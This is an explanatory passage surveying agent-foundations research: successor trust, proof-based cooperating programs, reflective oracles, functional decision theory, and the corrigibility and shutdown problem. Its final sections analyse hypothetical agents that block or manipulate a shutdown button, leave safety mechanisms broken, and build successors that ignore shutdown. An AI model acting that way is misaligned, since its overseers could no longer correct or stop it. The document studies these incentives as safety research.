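Too much trust also causes problems. In a 2014 conference paper, Fallenstein and Soares described an agent that has to press a button at some point but does not mind when. If it can freely trust its successor's reasoning, it can prove that the successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it concludes that it can safely wait. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox. A satisfactory theory has to let agents approve safe successors without letting them put off their task forever.

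Fallenstein proposed a partial solution called model polymorphism. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), she and Ramana Kumar adapted it for HOL, a theorem prover used to verify software. Their method lets the prover move from "φ is provable" to φ by assuming extra axioms about very large infinite sets. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers considered the paper high-risk but potentially high-reward. Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, so this was one of the few times someone from an established technical field worked directly on the problem. According to Soares, the follow-up was slow because HOL needed more development. MIRI hoped to encourage people in program verification to develop tools for systems that modify themselves. It did not plan to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

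Another way to avoid the obstacle is to drop the demand for proof. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, pointed out that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically. Soares and Fallenstein warned in their 2014 agenda that many of the obstacles carried over to early logics of probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) noted that Armstrong had not shown that such agents would approve their successors. They sketched basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. These first results for expected utility maximizers, the usual starting point for the theory of ideal choice, came twelve years after the obstacle was described.

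### Do heuristics escape the problem?

One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers doubted that the obstacle would ever matter, because he or she expected real agents to reason by heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, and to use logic only where it was useful. Soares answered that heuristics that approximate an unworkable method will probably not work well either. He added that the underlying difficulty, diagonalization, is not specific to logic. Diagonalizing against a reasoner means constructing a sentence or program that does the opposite of whatever the reasoner predicts about it, and this is also possible when the reasoner uses probabilities.

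Soares was right about diagonalization, since logical inductors do face liar-like sentences about their own prices and needed a careful construction to price them sensibly. But his argument applies only to heuristics that approximate proof search, and a network trained on data may not approximate it at all. Soares also conceded much of the adviser's case. He agreed that people would probably never prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the obstacle, since humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. He wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics. He thought the remaining disagreement was over two questions, which no theorem about self-trust could settle: how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of how a system reasons, and whether basic research could change what kind of advanced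 AI people build first.

### Two programs that prove they will cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Critch used these payoffs, with the first player's points listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player one point and costs the other player two points, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only their own move. The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they move. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.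 In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the program Howard and McAfee described form such a pair, and both cooperate.

This kind of cooperation is fragile because a stray comment in the code or a different programming language makes the two programs defect. Simulating the opponent also fails if the opponent does the same, because each simulation starts another without end. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

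When two FairBots meet, both of their proof searches succeed, even though each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The two programs can be written differently, as long as both follow the FairBot rule. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so PA ⊢ □A → B. Likewise PA ⊢ □B → A.
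2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. From steps 1 and 2, PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. Step 3 has the form □P → P, with "A and B" as P. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, so each program finds it and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The result depends on what the programs search for. If each program instead searches for a proof that the other will defect, and cooperates when it finds none, the same four steps show that both defect.

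FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns two points when it could have earned three. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can prove in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it, and prove in PA+1 that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and the absence of such a proof can't be shown in PA without assuming that PA is consistent.

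With the payoffs above, the four programs earn the following points:

| Points earned by | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs the check against DefectBot to tell FairBot from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues studied "modal agents", programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. Suppose such a program looks only at how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does, so the program must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

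Barasz and colleagues defended exploiting a program that always cooperates by comparing it to a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. They found no program that was best overall, because for any program one can write an opponent that punishes it for some arbitrary feature. They also said they had not shown that intelligent agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. In games with several cooperative outcomes, the players would still have to bargain over which one to choose.

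### Programs with limited time

The 2014 programs could search proofs of any length, so no computer could run them. Barasz and colleagues expected the results to hold for bounded searches too, and Critch worked out a version in detail. His FairBot searches only proofs of at most *k* characters. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most people expect both programs to run out of characters and defect.

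Write □ₙP for the statement that P has a proof of at most *n* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Critch proved that if

$$\vdash \forall k,\; \Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k),$$

then there is a threshold $\hat{k}$ such that

$$\vdash \forall k > \hat{k},\; p(k).$$

The function *f* sets the permitted proof length and must grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of *k*. For FairBot, *p*(*k*) is the statement that two copies with limit *k* cooperate. A single proof of fixed length covers every *k* above the threshold. Applying it to a particular *k* adds about as many characters as it takes to write *k*, which is roughly the logarithm of *k*. Once *k* is large enough, the whole proof fits within the limit and the programs find it.

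The theorem also covers programs that differ from each other, provided that each cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will, and allows longer proofs against opponents with longer code. Any two such programs cooperate once their limits on proof length are high enough. The result is computable but not practical, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version in 2019. Critch thought the result challenged causal decision theory, because a FairBot's printed answer has no causal effect on its opponent's.

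### Reflective oracles

Proof-based programs avoid an endless regress by reasoning about each other's code without running it. Reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that Wyeth and Hutter later favoured for repairing AIXI, avoid it by answering some questions at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced them in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can ask the oracle whether any given program, including one that consults the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random with any odds.

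Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, the program would always do the opposite, and the answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that one oracle can meet all such conditions at once.

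The same mechanism works for two players. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player asks the oracle which side the opponent is more likely to show. No pair of definite answers can be right, because the player who wants a mismatch would switch sides, and then the other would follow. The only consistent answers are random ones that lead both players to show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, even though each treats the other as an ordinary part of its environment. These agents therefore defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where FairBots cooperate.

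Reflective oracles also helped with a problem in game theory from 1993. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game and learn about each other by updating probabilities. They proved that the players come to predict each other, and approach a Nash equilibrium, if each starts by giving some positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. This "grain of truth" condition is hard to meet. If each player considers every computable strategy and no others, the best response to those beliefs is generally not computable, so each player uses a strategy that the other has ruled out. AIXI has the same problem when it shares a world with another AIXI.

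Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, replaced computable strategies with those that a program can compute with access to a reflective oracle. Given the oracle, a player can compute its best response, so the response belongs to the same class and no player has to rule out the other's strategy. The players may still do badly if they do not know the rules of their environment, because their initial beliefs may discourage them from trying actions that would teach them something. The paper showed that players approach an equilibrium if they use a method that explores enough, such as Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

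Leike and colleagues called their solution purely theoretical, but they proved that a program can approximate a suitable oracle through guesses that converge on its answers, although the program cannot determine how close it is. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the work to a much wider range of games. They thought that because a suitable oracle can be approximated, it is at least distantly plausible that human beliefs and strategies meet the grain of truth condition. Some reflective oracles cannot be approximated this way, and it remains unclear whether reflective oracles are the only natural solution.

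### Uptake in game theory and machine learning

Game theorists studied programs that read each other's code before MIRI did, so they already had a use for a more robust form of cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld found a simpler method in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is certain to end, because at some level one of them cooperates without running the other. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that this program and the proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other. In the same year, Critch published a study of such games with Michael Dennis of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleague Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook.

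Language models can now play these games without formal proofs, because a model can read a program and judge what it will probably do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs to play against each other, with each player's code visible to the other. The models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies. This brings the 2014 paper's setting closer to practice, but a model's guess about a program does not provide the guarantee that protects FairBot from exploitation.

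Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google took up the problem of embedded agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, and so treat themselves as part of the world they are learning about. Such an agent can take its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, which allows forms of cooperation that standard learning agents cannot reach. This work is stronger evidence that other researchers took up agent foundations than the 2025 paper on the grain of truth, because two of that paper's four authors had written the 2016 solution. Meulemans and colleagues wanted to improve the theory of multi-agent learning, where standard methods assume a stable environment even though other learners keep changing it.

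The problem of trusting a successor attracted less outside interest than the work on cooperation. Game theorists already routinely studied players who predict one another, and engineers who train several agents together now face a version of that problem. Neither group had much reason to ask when a reasoner should approve its own replacement. The established field closest to that question was program verification, and MIRI's main connection to it was Kumar's work on a single theorem prover.

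## Functional decision theory

Two FairBots cooperate even though neither program's move causes the other's. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) based a general decision rule on this kind of non-causal connection. Philosophers already had two rival theories, evidential and causal decision theory. Under all three theories, an agent maximizes expected utility. The theories differ only in how the agent should imagine the results of each available action.

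### Three rules for choosing

Under evidential decision theory, an agent takes the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. It calculates the expected value *V* of the outcome, conditional on each action *a*:

$$\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{Act} = a)$$

Under causal decision theory, only the effects of an action count. Yudkowsky and Soares expressed this with the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which works on a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The operator sets the action to *a*, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest of the graph alone:

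$$\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{Act} = a))$$

A functional decision theorist treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome:

$$\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P, G) = a))$$

*P* stands for the agent's probabilities, and *G* is a graph of mathematical and causal dependence. The variable FDT(*P*, *G*) represents the output of the agent's decision procedure. When the agent imagines a different output, it also imagines changes to everything that depends on that output, including the behaviour of any copy of itself.

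Yudkowsky and Soares called this relation subjunctive dependence and illustrated it with two working pocket calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and if the correct answer were different, both would show that answer instead. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, because repainting one would not change the other's color.

### Newcomb's problem

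The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

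An evidential decision theorist takes one box. Given that choice, the chance that the box is full is 99 percent, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. On this calculation, taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because nothing the agent does now can change their contents. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor's box contains the $1,000,000. Taking only that box is then worth $1,000,000*p*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the choice. A good predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so she leaves the box empty.

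The functional decision theorist gets the same figures as the evidential one, $990,000 and $11,000, for a different reason. The predictor had an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, so her prediction depends on what that procedure outputs. No influence has to travel back in time, just as two calculators can give the same answer without sending each other a signal.

Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational people, and that anyone can invent a predictor who pays people for following a bad rule. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that the predictor in this problem pays for a choice, regardless of how the agent reached it. They claimed their theory does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They admitted they could not define fairness formally.

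### A letter about termites

XOR blackmail, a case Soares and Fallenstein devised in 2015, distinguishes functional from evidential decision theory. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. The letter explains this rule.

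Once the letter has arrived, paying proves that there are no termites, and refusing proves that there are. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, because she would rather learn that she had lost $1,000 than $1,000,000. Anyone who can predict her can repeatedly extract money from her by arranging for payment to coincide with good news.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1 percent. A homeowner who always refuses such letters loses an average of $10,000 to termites. One who always pays has termites just as often and also pays $1,000 in the other 99 percent of cases, so she loses an average of $10,990. A homeowner's decision procedure affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites, so a functional decision theorist refuses. A causal decision theorist also refuses, because paying does not remove termites.

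### Copies, predictors and threats

MIRI was interested in these puzzles because it expected AI systems to face them often. People rarely meet a reliable predictor or an exact copy of themselves, but programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Programmers also routinely base their choices on what they expect a system to do. Two copies of a causal decision theorist would betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma.

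A second case from 2015 concerns threats. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts payment. Once the program is running, causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, which makes them good targets. A functional decision theorist refuses, and a blackmailer who foresees this leaves them alone. If she wrongly expected payment 0.09 percent of the time, refusing would cost $900 on average, less than the $1,000 for always paying. If her error rate were above 0.1 percent, the functional decision theorist would pay.

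The choice of decision theory also affects whether an agent would want to modify itself. An agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to face predictors later would prefer to switch to a different theory, because switching now can influence predictions that haven't been made yet. It would still take both boxes if the prediction came before the switch. Designers could therefore expect an AI system with this theory to replace it if the system could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that an agent following functional decision theory would have no such reason to switch in fair problems, though they did not prove it.

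Language models have made the case of copies more concrete, since one company can run many instances of the same model. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and put them to models from several companies. Some questions had answers that all decision theorists accept, and others covered disputed cases. Models that did better on the agreed questions tended to favour evidential theory on the disputed ones. Evidential and functional theory both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so choosing one box does not show which theory, if either, a model follows. A model's answer to a written question is also weak evidence of how it would act towards a real copy.

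### Bad advice

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published parts of his referee report on the paper and called some of the theory's advice "insane". Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thought this person should obviously pay. He considered it irrelevant that people who refuse get blackmailed less often, because this person is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

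William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gave a more extreme example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and is now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. If she had predicted left, she would have put nothing in either box. A functional decision theorist takes the left box and burns to death, reasoning that if their decision procedure outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and didn't put a bomb in the box. MacAskill thought that any acceptable theory must tell an agent who is certain of the result of each action to take the action with the best result.

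Demski replied in comments on MacAskill's post that one should judge a policy by its expected value before the prediction. People who go left almost always avoid the $100 fee that people who go right almost always pay. He compared someone who then objects to the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. Another commenter thought the usual intuition might come from a kind of selfishness, in which people care about themselves but not about the predictor's simulation of them. Updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, cannot express that preference.

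Demski's reply shows that the advice follows from a consistent standard, but it gives critics no reason to accept that standard. Schwarz agreed that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. He preferred to compare theories by how well their followers do once they are in a given situation, however they got there, but conceded that he could not prove this test was right.

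MacAskill thought the two sides were partly answering different questions. Causal and evidential decision theory are accounts of which act is right, while Yudkowsky and Soares often seemed to ask which procedure an agent would do best to have. A causal decision theorist can hold that betrayal is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma but that it is better to be a cooperative person. Schwarz made a related proposal, that designers change what the agent wants. An agent that follows causal decision theory will cooperate with its twin if it cares about the twin, and will refuse to pay a blackmailer if it has enough pride. MIRI was concerned with what to build, but MacAskill expected the best procedure for an AI system to be messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the system's computing power and surroundings.

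### Which computations are the same?

Functional decision theory requires a way to tell whether a predictor's reasoning depends on the agent's procedure. MacAskill doubted that there is always a fact of the matter. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when an ordinary calculator would not. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function if it means "positive", and nothing in the machinery settles which description is correct. Under a loose enough interpretation, some process in the American economy might also match the agent's procedure, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

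Demski agreed that a good account must rule out cases like the economy, but he did not have one. He thought other subjects need such an account anyway. For example, someone who believes that suffering depends on which computations a brain performs must also assume that there is a fact about what the brain computes.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem may not model the agent's reasoning, and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. MacAskill argued that functional decision theory would then treat the link between the prediction and the agent's choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking two boxes, although the case for taking one did not seem to depend on how the predictor works. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accepted this result for a predictor who looks only at eye colour. Their position is consistent, but it means that the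 theory gives its best-known advice, to take one box, only for some kinds of predictor.

### Supposing that mathematics were different

A procedure that outputs "one box" for a given input does so by mathematical necessity, so an agent evaluating the alternative has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false. Schwarz pointed out that in ordinary logic, everything follows from such a falsehood. Supposing that the procedure outputs "two boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. The resulting probabilities may also violate the usual laws, so Schwarz doubted Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a standard theorem supporting causal decision theory also applies to functional decision theory.

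Yudkowsky and Soares regarded the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Their formula avoids the problem by taking the graph *G* as given. Causal decision theorists also start from a graph, but they could use Pearl's methods for inferring causes from observation and experiment. Nobody had an equivalent method for mathematical dependence, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) still listed this as the theory's biggest open problem.

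Logical induction helps with the objection about probabilities, but Demski said it had so far yielded only something closer to evidential theory. He called the lack of an account of these suppositions a "grave difficulty", but argued that rival theories cannot avoid it. A causal decision theorist that is itself a program also faces the five-and-ten problem if it can prove what it will do. If Demski is right, this difficulty is no reason to prefer causal theory. Functional theory still lacks the part an engineer would need, because an AI system would have to work out its own graph, while a philosopher can draw the one for Newcomb's problem by hand.

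### Reception among philosophers

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He had recommended major revisions and thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision. By his account, it made a significant point but was unclear, criticized rival theories superficially, and overlooked similar proposals by the philosophers Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. He also noted that leading journals accept fewer than 5 percent of submissions, so the rejection is only weak evidence against the idea.

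A clearer presentation did reach a leading journal. Soares wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020. The paper concentrates on cases in which causal theory looks worse than it does in Newcomb's problem. In one of them, Death predicts where a traveller will be tomorrow and goes there. The traveller can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where those who die get to talk to the gods. The payoffs in dollars are:

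| Traveller goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus has a lower payoff than either city in every column, so a causal decision theorist never climbs it. But Death always predicts correctly, so the traveller can get only 0 in either city or 500 on Olympus, and both functional and evidential decision theorists climb. Levinstein and Soares used a different problem, XOR blackmail, to argue against evidential decision theory. They acknowledged that functional decision theory still needed an account of impossible suppositions and of similarity between algorithms.

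Few philosophers adopted functional decision theory. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that academic decision theorists did not take it seriously, and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy compared philosophers' lack of interest in MIRI's work with that of AI researchers. The philosopher Preston Greene, however, defended the theory's standard of judging decision theories by how well their followers do, and described it as an improvement on an earlier proposal. Other philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and Gauthier, had already developed related ideas, so those who wanted to study commitment or defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem did not need MIRI's version. Later work on agent foundations, including Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, continued to use Newcomb-like problems as a test.

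The public argument continued mostly on forums close to MIRI. A reply to a critical post from June 2026 claimed that a significant share of the most accomplished philosophers working in industry, including at AI companies, accept some form of functional decision theory. It gave no names or figures. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* described the debate as an impasse between people with opposite intuitions about the same cases.

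## Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

A better decision theory helps an agent pursue its goal, but it does not help people who have given the agent the wrong goal. The 2014 agenda dealt with that case under the heading of error tolerance. At about the same time, three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford turned it into a mathematical problem in a workshop paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

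As the 2014 agenda noted, most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction. Penalties for deception would not remove this reason. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalties did not cover. Soares and colleagues compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist.

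### Utility indifference

They studied shutdown as the simplest form of correction. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function, $U_N$, describes the normal goal and may contain mistakes. Another, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function *U* that meets five conditions:

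1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds subordinate systems and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from continuing and 2 from shutting down. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its shutdown button will be pressed, its expected utility is 6. If it gives up one unit to block the button, its expected utility rises to 9. If shutting down were instead worth 20, the agent would want the button pressed and might deliberately cause harm to provoke this.

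Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, adds a compensation term *f* to the value of shutdown:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if someone does} \end{cases}$$

For the agent to be indifferent, both cases must have the same expected utility after any first action $a_1$. Solving for *f* gives

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

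In the example, the compensation is 10 − 2 = 8, so shutting down is also worth 10. If the agent spends one unit blocking the button, continuing is worth only 9 and the compensation falls to 7. The agent then gets 9 whether or not the button is pressed, which is less than the 10 it gets by leaving the button alone. After a press, it can no longer affect the compensation, so it maximizes $U_S$ and shuts down.

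The drawback of this balance is that the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues proved that, until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes $U_N$ and is certain nobody will press it. Suppose the button's wire comes loose and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1 units. The agent expects 9.9 units with the repair and 10 without it, so it leaves the wire loose.

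The agent also has no reason to make the systems it builds obey shutdown commands. For example, it might have to write control software for heavy construction machinery. Software that ignores shutdown commands is slightly easier to write, which raises the value of continuing to 10.1. A shutdown would now be disastrous because the machines would keep running, so its value falls from 2 to −1,000. The compensation rises to 1,010.1 to make up the difference, so the agent expects 10.1 whether or not it is shut down. It therefore chooses the dangerous software, and would do so for any saving in effort, however small, regardless of the harm.

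Compensating the agent for a press can also fail in a subtler way. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected payoff is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the value of continuing, given no press, would be 10, and the compensation would make a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm. Like the homeowner who pays the letter-writer in XOR blackmail, it arranges to receive good news without improving the facts.

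Soares and colleagues thought a better account of counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. They considered the failure over successors harder because it follows from the compensation itself. A version of Armstrong's method avoids that failure but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Two of the five conditions also conflict, because an agent that only maximizes $U_N$ before a press will not give up any $U_N$ to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Requiring it to preserve that behaviour above all else would not work either, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

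### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the machine a different goal. The robot tries to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth 10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, a rational person will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better when the robot believes the action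 could be either good or bad. The robot has an incentive to keep its off switch because the person's decision to press it gives the robot information about its goal.

This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that is sure it knows what the person wants will defer only if it also believes the person never makes a mistake. Refusing to defer is sometimes reasonable, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a person and a robot that see different things, and finds that more information can make the robot defer more or less.

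The theorem assumes that the machine is already trying to satisfy the person's real preferences. Soares and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty in 2015 with the example of a system that maximizes people's internal satisfaction but is unsure how to do so. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty helps only if the machine is trying to learn what people actually want. The off-switch game therefore explains why a machine that has the right aim but doesn't know how to achieve it would accept correction, while the 2015 problem was about a machine whose aim might be wrong.

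### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to the original question without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. Thornley proved that an agent that prefers the outcome where the button is not pressed will try to prevent a press, and that an agent that prefers the outcome where it is pressed will try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and does not care about tampering with the button in itself.

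Another theorem concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. Thornley imagined an agent that discovers between zero and five facts over either a short or a long life, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. For a life of a given length, the agent always prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and three in a long one, it must therefore prefer four in the long life to three in the short one. It can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 it has a reason to influence the button. Thornley also proved that an agent willing to give up some of its goal now for more later will in some cases make that sacrifice to manipulate the button. More patient agents will sacrifice more, so the qualities that make an agent useful also make it harder to shut down.

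Thornley meant the theorems to guide design, because a safe agent has to violate at least one of their conditions. He chose to drop completeness, the assumption that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often seem to violate it too. Someone who cannot choose between two very different careers may still be unable to choose after one employer offers an extra $100, whereas an indifferent person would take the job with the extra money.

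In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent could prefer one short life to another of the same length, but would have no preference between any short life and any long one. He proved that under some further conditions the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lifespans, so it has no reason to spend resources on delaying or hastening its shutdown. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with incomplete preferences choose strategies that are worse than an available alternative whatever happens. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against that claim.

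Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simulated agents this way in 2026. The agents collected coins on a small grid, where they could press a button to delay their shutdown. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever lifespan they had, while choosing between lifespans almost at random. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) pointed out that such an agent would ignore the delay button half the time even if the longer life offered far more coins. This loss is partly deliberate, since an agent that valued the extra time would also have a reason to resist shutdown. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents without this training are to resist.

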